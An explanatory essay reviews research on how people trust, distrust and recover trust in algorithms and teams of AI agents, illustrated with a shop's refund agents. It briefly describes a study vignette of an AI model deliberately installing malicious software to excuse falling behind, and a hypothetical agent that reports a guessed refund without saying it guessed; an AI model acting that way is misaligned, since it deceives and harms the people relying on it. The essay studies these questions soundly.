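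The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the right answers, another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the right answers, a third did both, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

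The model predicted better than the participants but was far from perfect. Its predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, which means about 18% of them were close enough to earn money. The participants' own predictions would have earned $1.38.

In a later experiment with 1,036 people, the model had a bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers and were off by about eight places on average, while the model was off by about four. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* recalculate people's choices from the published data.

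| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model (student forecasts) | Chose the model (airline forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's results cut the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24% in the first experiment and from 57% to 43% in the airline experiment. Seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both their own results and the model's, and the model had done better than 610 of them. Even these 610 were generally less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen its results, although in one smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

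Pride in one's own judgment doesn't fully explain this loss of trust. In another study, people chose between the model and an earlier participant, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. But they chose the model more often than people who were choosing between it and themselves, so resistance may be strongest when software would replace a person's own judgment.

People also seem to have taken the model's mistakes as a sign that the model was bad, even though the mistakes showed that the task was hard too. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would be close enough 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's results guessed 28% for the model and 33% for themselves, although nobody had told them how well they were doing.

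### Before the first mistake

Most people who hadn't seen the model's results chose it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the same preference in *Algorithm appreciation*, across several kinds of task where people had no feedback on the algorithm's performance. They also point out how much people already rely on algorithms for advice, such as when they search the web or choose a film. This preference is compatible with algorithm aversion, because someone can prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after an error.

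Some experiments have found no such loss of trust. In one, students chose ten times between an investment algorithm and a human fund manager, and saw the results after each choice. When both charged the same fee, 56% chose the algorithm at first and 63% did at the end. The students reacted the same way to bad results from the algorithm as to bad results from the manager. When the fees differed, more than 80% chose the cheaper option.

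In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Their aversion to the algorithm declined with experience. In a partial replication of Dietvorst's work, people decided whether to let an algorithm handle dismissals and promotions. They tended to hand over dismissals more than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first.

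The results may differ because people in the investment and share-price experiments could keep comparing and change their minds, while Dietvorst's participants made a single choice after 10 or 15 examples. A shop's staff are more like the people in the investment and share-price experiments if they use the agents every day, and more like Dietvorst's participants if a manager asks them after a two-week trial whether to keep the agents.

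### Did people expect a perfect machine?

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s that people expect machines to work almost perfectly but know that other people make mistakes. Researchers call this expectation of machines the *perfect automation schema*. As a result, an error damages trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

Dietvorst's airline experiment gives this idea some support. People who had seen nothing expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it would have managed about six. After seeing ten of its predictions, they expected about 15. But they expected only about nine from themselves, and every group thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right. Even among people who thought this, seeing the model's results reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect therefore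 can't explain all of the aversion.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that the evidence has become more mixed since then. In three other experiments, people judged loan applications, X-rays or chemical containers with advice from an AI, a simpler computer system or a human expert. In all three, people advised by the expert reported the most trust after the task. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 for the expert and 66 for the AI. A wrong recommendation clearly lowered trust in two of the three tasks, but people were no more forgiving of the expert than of the machines.

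These participants didn't expect perfection either. In the X-ray task, they estimated that their adviser was right 77% of the time, although it had been right at least 90%. Calling the human helper an "expert" may have mattered, because earlier experiments hadn't done so. The perfect automation schema may therefore apply mainly when people compare a machine with an ordinary person.

### Easy mistakes

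The kind of mistake also matters. In two experiments, people searched images for targets with an automated aid. Some saw the aid fail only on difficult images, while others saw it fail on images a person would find easy. People who had seen easy mistakes trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult images, where they needed it most, and their overall performance suffered. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

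Losing trust in a human colleague who fails at an easy task makes sense, because someone who can't add up a short bill probably can't prepare a tax return. But software can fail at something people find easy and still do well at something they find hard. A clerk who sees the shop's reader pick the wrong kettle may stop using it for orders with part-returns and several discount codes, even if it handles those better than the clerk does.

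The researchers suggest telling users exactly where an aid is weak. For the shop, a useful warning would be that when a customer has bought two similar products, the reader often guesses. The clerk would then have reason to check those refunds but not to distrust the rest.

### The belief that machines can't learn

When Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to compare the model with a human forecaster, people rated the human better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a machine to keep making the same mistake after a person would have learned to avoid it.

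In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people less averse to it. This is stronger evidence than ratings alone, because the researchers changed the belief and saw behaviour change with it.

Reich and colleagues say that the assumption is often wrong. For AI agents, whether it is wrong depends on how the firm runs them. If nobody changes the reader's instructions, memory or model, the reader may make the same guess about the next customer with two kettles. The shop shouldn't advertise that its agents learn unless it has a process for updating them when mistakes are reported.

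### Wrong and sure of it

A mistake can damage trust more when the AI seemed certain. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Players saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The questions had fictional premises, so players couldn't look up the answers.

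For the comparison group, the AI was right 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. For another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the comparison group, and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

A third group saw the AI give five right answers with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they still earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, versus 5.2 for the comparison group and 4.0 for the group that saw confident mistakes. Players had been using the AI's confidence to decide which answers to accept, and both confident mistakes and low-confidence right answers made that signal less useful.

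The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes. One mistake reduced bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. The effect grew with each additional mistake up to five, then levelled off. Players who had seen five mistakes bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after that, so their bets had not recovered over 25 questions with normal confidence.

The shop's reader made this kind of mistake when it told the checker "Broken kettle, £65, refund requested" without mentioning that it had guessed. A clerk who later discovers the guess has reason to doubt every other order number the reader has given without a caveat. If the reader had said that two orders were possible, the same wrong choice would have damaged the clerk's trust less.

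### Why trust falls faster than it recovers

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust in an automated memory aid after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed their ratings more than its successes did. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this with a model that works like a weighted count. A person's trust is

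α / (α + β),

where α is the weighted count of successes and β is the weighted count of failures. Each new success adds a fixed amount to α, and each new failure adds a fixed amount, usually larger, to β.

Suppose a clerk starts with one success and one failure, so trust is 0.5. The shop's agents then handle 20 refunds correctly, which raises trust to 21/22, or 0.95. The next refund goes wrong, and the clerk counts it as five failures, so trust falls to 21/27, or 0.78. (The weights of one and five are invented for this example.) The agents now need 105 more successes to bring trust back to 0.95.

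The weight of five explains only part of that number. Before the failure, the clerk's count was 21 to 1, and trust returns to its old level only when that ratio does. Each unit added to the failures therefore needs 21 more successes to balance it, so five units need 105. If the clerk counted the failure only once, trust would fall to 0.91 and the agents would still need 21 successes to restore it. So recovery can be slow even for someone who gives failures no extra weight, and the more a person trusted the system before, the more successes recovery takes.

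The first 18 successes restore half of the lost trust, and the other half takes 87 more. But agents that handle 99% of refunds correctly have only a 35% chance of handling 105 refunds in a row without another failure, so the clerk's trust may drop again before it has fully recovered.

In this model, trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability and the two weights. With the invented weights, trust settles at 0.95 for agents that are right 99% of the time, but at only 0.79 for agents that are right 95% of the time. The failures keep trust permanently below the agents' real success rate.

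Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that searched for threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of trust had a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang estimated the weights separately for each person and found that failures generally weighed more than successes. They report the estimates as distributions and give no single ratio that could replace the invented five to one.

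The model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust fluctuated much more than it predicted, and four people almost always reported very low trust, however well the drones performed. The model also assumes that the system's ability stays the same and that people see at once whether each task succeeded. Neither assumption holds for many AI agents, because firms update them and customers may never learn that a refund was wrong.

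It also treats every failure alike, although some matter more to the person affected. According to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust generally grew as they saw an AI's accurate results, but both their trust and their performance on the next task dropped after following the AI left them worse off than their own judgment would have.

### What repairs trust?

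An apology or a good explanation might make a failure count for less. If the clerk then counted the failure twice instead of five times, trust would fall to 0.88 and would need 42 successes to recover instead of 105.

Experiments with robots suggest that what a machine says after a failure affects how much trust it regains. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews studies in which a robot that accepted blame for a failure restored more trust than one that denied it. In some conditions, denying blame was worse than saying nothing. Promises are risky because breaking one reduces trust more sharply than failing after a simpler attempt to repair trust. An agent that writes "this won't happen again" may be promising something that neither it nor the shop can guarantee.

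Apologies, explanations and promises also restore less trust each time they are used. This is reasonable, since a second apology for the same mistake suggests that nothing changed after the first. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct their own errors, cites research in which no statement fully restored trust after repeated failures. It also cites work in which people who were shown that a system had really improved trusted it more than they had originally.

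People need more to regain trust when the harm is more serious. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological research on people and computers, concludes that a simple apology and explanation can be enough after a minor failure, but that people need compensation and commitments with clear dates after a serious one. A customer who received £40 for a £65 kettle should get the missing £25 before any explanation of how the agents work.

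Another remedy is to give people some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. They also lost less confidence in it after seeing how it performed. Their adjustments often made the forecasts worse, but a good forecast with small changes can still be better than one a person makes alone.

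The shop could let a clerk change any refund by up to £5. That might make clerks more willing to use the agents, but it wouldn't let them correct a £65 refund that should have been £40. They would also need a way to stop a refund altogether. The right limit depends on whether the agents' mistakes are usually small.

All of these methods can also make people trust a system more than it deserves. If the shop apologises well but doesn't fix the reader, clerks will go back to accepting its guesses. The shop should first correct the fault, then show the clerks how often the reader has chosen the right order since the fix.

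### Losing trust or becoming more careful?

Someone who starts checking an agent's work may still trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) concluded that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. People can rely on a machine too much (*misuse*) or too little (*disuse*). They can avoid both by considering how often the machine is wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how much work checking takes.

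Suppose the agents get 3% of refunds wrong, and a check that catches every mistake costs £1 of a clerk's time. If a mistake costs £25, the agents' mistakes cost an average of 75p per refund, so checking isn't worth it. If a mistake on a large order costs £500, the average is £15 per refund, so the clerk should check every refund on a large order. The clerk expects the agents to be wrong equally often in both cases, but should rely on them less for large orders.

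A single mistake should change that expectation only as far as it provides new information. If the clerk knows that the agents made 30 mistakes in their last 1,000 refunds, one more raises the rate from 3.0% to 3.1%. If the clerk has seen only ten refunds, all of them correct, the first mistake should change the expectation much more. A mistake should also count for more if it reveals a cause that will recur, such as the reader's habit of guessing between similar orders.

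*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how their trust had changed after a language model gave them false information. Of those surveyed, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large drop hadn't known that models invent facts until the survey showed them an example, and one wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

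More often, people said they generally trusted the models but stayed critical. Another 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, for example when making an important decision. Only two participants said they had reduced their use of the models. These are self-reports, and people may check less often than they say.

Caution also depends on noticing mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a language model's reasoning, some of which contained errors. Those who spotted an error reported much lower trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. People were less likely to spot an error if they agreed with the model's answer.

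People can therefore trust agents too little after seeing one mistake and too much when many mistakes are hidden. A firm could keep its users' trust by making errors harder to see, but users would then rely on the agents when they shouldn't. The shop could instead show clerks a running total of the mistakes that agents and people make on the same kinds of refund. Seeing 10 or 15 individual forecasts compared didn't win over most of Dietvorst's participants, so the shop should also look at whether the totals change which refunds its clerks check.

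## Does one agent's mistake damage trust in the others?

A clerk who catches the shop's reader picking the wrong kettle has a reason to doubt the reader, but it's less obvious whether the clerk should also doubt the policy checker and the payer. With *component-specific trust*, a person judges each part of a system by its own record, so the clerk would lose trust only in the reader. With *system-wide trust*, a person judges all the parts alike, so the clerk would trust the checker and the payer less too. Most research on this question concerns cockpit instruments and other simple automation.

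### One faulty gauge among eight

Keller and Rice tested whether an unreliable automated aid lowers people's trust in other aids or only in itself, in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment and its result. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could follow its advice or ignore it. An unreliable aid lowered their trust in a reliable one.

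In that experiment, the faulty aid was half of the system. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight gauges, with only one faulty aid. That aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, for an average of about 96%. People still relied less on the seven good aids. If they had simply averaged the eight records, one bad aid would have made little difference.

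In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) report that distrust spread both when the faulty aid missed real problems and when it raised false alarms, but that false alarms did more damage. If the same holds for the shop, a checker that keeps querying good refunds could reduce trust in the other agents more than one that lets bad refunds through.

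Distrust can also spread to devices that people have never used. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens less than people who imagined an ordinary flight. A second survey, about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, had a similar result. People who felt most negative about failing automation lost the most trust, while age, income and education didn't help predict the loss. Because the flight was imagined, real passengers might react differently.

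### When is it reasonable to doubt them all?

One part's failure is evidence about another if the same cause could make both fail. The passengers may have been right to trust the landing gear less after the oxygen masks failed, since the same airline maintains both.

Suppose the shop's three agents run on one model, and the clerk thinks the model is equally likely to be good or poor. Each agent gets 1% of refunds wrong if the model is good and 10% if it is poor, so the clerk expects each agent to be wrong 5.5% of the time. If the reader makes a mistake on the first refund, the chance that the model is poor rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. The clerk should now expect the checker to be wrong on about 9% of refunds, without having seen it make a mistake. If the agents ran on unrelated models, the clerk's estimate for the checker should stay at 5.5%.

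In the gauge experiments, the good aids never failed, so distrusting them was a mistake. This kind of mistake can also hurt performance. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites a flight simulation in which people who judged all the aids alike performed worse, even on the parts with reliable aids.

### What helps people tell the parts apart?

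Some people do judge each part of a system separately. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Their trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process* found that, in a similar task, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. If the reader or the checker makes a mistake, a clerk might therefore be more likely to distrust both when they look like two features of one assistant than when they look like two agents.

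Lopez and colleagues suggest that experience with a system helps people judge its parts separately. Lee and Moray's participants took part over several days, while most studies that found system-wide trust gave people little time with the system. Many of those studies also put people under time pressure or gave them a second task. These explanations were proposed after the fact, and nobody had yet tested whether more experience changes how people judge the parts.

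Two simpler remedies failed to stop distrust from spreading. Telling people how each component had performed led them to trust some more than others, but one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones. Giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes didn't work either.

People may find it easier to judge a person and an AI separately. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) measured how people judged a human expert, an AI and the team after the expert made an error. The error lowered trust in the expert but had no clear effect on trust in the AI or the team.

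AI agents also differ in how they respond to a teammate's mistake. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) put language-model agents in a survival game where checking a teammate's work used up resources and accepting a wrong answer could be fatal. It measured trust by how much less an agent checked than a version of the same model with no memory. After a failure, some models mainly increased their checks on the agent that had failed, while others became more cautious about the whole team. Suspicion lasted much longer after several failures close together than after the same number spread out. If the shop's orchestrator became more cautious about the whole team, one mistake by the reader could make it use tokens rechecking every agent.

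### From one AI to all AIs

One AI's mistake can damage trust in others. In 13 studies with 3,724 people, reported in *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people who learned that a government AI had made a mistake in providing a public service, such as allocating benefits, thought worse of other AIs doing similar work. People generalised less from a human's failure. Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing AIs as more alike than humans are.

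*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a similar pattern in moral judgments. Some participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, while others read about one that installed ordinary software. They then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally, from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, the bad act raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and the rating of human assistants from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between the increases wasn't statistically significant. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The rating of AIs rose from 2.5 to 3.6 when Ezal was an AI, while the rating of humans barely changed when Ezal was human. Even after the bad act, people rated AIs as less likely to act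 immorally than humans.

These results concern deliberate wrongdoing in a story, so they don't measure how much an honest mistake would reduce trust. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied performance instead and found that seeing one algorithm perform badly could make people less willing to use unrelated ones.

People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. When people ended one task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Both good and bad impressions carried over, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

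None of these studies tested whether a user who sees one language-model agent fail loses trust in the rest of its team. It is reasonable to infer from them that this happens, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Twenty agents with a 1% error rate

A large team gives users more chances to see a mistake. Suppose 20 agents each contribute to every task, and each independently makes a noticeable error 1% of the time. The user then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of seeing at least one error on a given task. On average, the first error appears within five or six tasks, compared with 100 for a single agent. Someone who judges all the agents alike might then consider each one unreliable, although each is right 99% of the time.

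The calculation assumes that the agents make errors independently and that the user sees every error. If 30% of each agent's errors came from a cause that affected all 20 at once, the user would see an error on about 13% of tasks. If the errors were independent but the user noticed only one in five, the user would notice an error on about 4% of tasks.

Many visible errors may do no harm. If checks correct 90% of the errors and any remaining error spoils the result, the final result is wrong on only about 2% of tasks. A user who sees only the results sees far fewer mistakes than one who watches the agents work, although both use the same system.

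Whether a user sees every error or only the results could make a large difference to trust. If one failure counts as much as five successes, a rule invented for this example, trust in Guo and Yang's model would settle at about 0.91 for the user who sees only results and 0.47 for the user who sees every error. The second user may be treating successful corrections as failures. Labeling a corrected error "caught and corrected before payment" might prevent this, but that is a guess.

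### Persuaded by agents that agree

A group of agents can also influence people too much, particularly when the agents agree. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same whether one agent made them all or several split them.

When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved opinions towards their own view by an average of 0.5 points on a six-point scale. With one agent, opinions moved slightly the other way. Five agents weren't significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because some people resisted the pressure to agree. The share who described feeling this pressure rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of".

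Participants didn't see larger groups as more accurate, so the influence appears to have been mainly social. The topics had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether agents that agree with each other persuade people of something false.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used questions with known answers. Participants predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They answered once, read advice from one, three or five simulated AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI, or most of the AIs, disagreed.

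| Prediction | One AI, wrong | Three AIs, two wrong | Three AIs, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Second date | 56% | 65% | 32% |

People gave up correct answers much more often when all three AIs were wrong than when one of the three was right. People with three wrong AIs also did so more often than people advised by a single wrong AI. The second comparison is less certain because it involves different participants and because the questions all three AIs got wrong may have been harder.

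Following a unanimous panel was often sensible. When all three AIs were right about income, people who had first answered incorrectly switched to the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 46% when one AI disagreed. Overall, people with three AIs answered 73.7% of the income questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for people with one AI. Five AIs helped no more than three. When five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy didn't improve and their confidence generally fell.

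Agreement between AI agents is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the agents tend to make the same mistakes, but a user who sees three matching answers can't tell from the answers alone whether this is the case. Developers should therefore tell users when a system's agents run on the same model.

### One voice or several?

The shop could present its agents as one assistant, or give the reader, checker and payer separate names and show when they disagree. The choice affects trust, blame and the chance that someone notices an error.

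Lopez and colleagues tested how one agent's mistakes affect trust in the others, using 82 students and a simulated smart home. Voice assistants adjusted the lights in four rooms, with either one voice for the whole house or a different named voice for each room. Everything worked at first, then the living room lights began to fail 40% of the time. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the failures began.

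| Room | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, only the living room lost a statistically significant amount of trust. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. The working lights may have seemed better next to the faulty ones, or people may still have been learning how reliable the working lights were. Separate voices limited the change in trust to the room with the faulty lights, but the experiment doesn't show that a single voice spreads distrust. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often people used the automation.

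The findings of Biswas and colleagues suggest that a single assistant would carry its reputation, good or bad, from one job to the next. Separate names might limit this, but Ezal's name didn't stop people from thinking worse of AIs in general. Whether names would help with a team of language-model agents is untested.

The effects on blame are mostly inferred. If the agents speak with one voice, a customer can blame only the assistant or the shop, which is fair because the shop should answer for the refund. A clerk who wants to know what to check would learn more from separate agents, but could easily blame the wrong one. The faulty smart-home assistant announced its own failures, but in the shop, the payer agent might announce a £65 refund that was wrong because the reader agent had guessed. The payer might then lose the trust that the reader should have lost. If the shop names its agents,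 it would also need to provide a record of where each fact came from.

There is better support for showing people when the AIs disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that one dissenting AI can help people hold on to a correct answer, although it also makes them less likely to accept good advice. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on them, so the useful part may be the disagreement itself. A single assistant could say "one of three checks found a second kettle" without introducing three characters, but none of these experiments tested that design.

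I would give customers a single assistant that tells them when it is unsure, and show clerks the separate agents, with any disagreement first. The shop could test this with simulated refunds and planted mistakes, giving half of its clerks the single assistant and half the separate agents. It should count how many mistakes each group catches, which agent they blame, and how often they recheck work that was right. Asking clerks how much they trust the system wouldn't be enough, because in the smart home the number of voices affected how much trust people reported but had no measurable effect on what they did.
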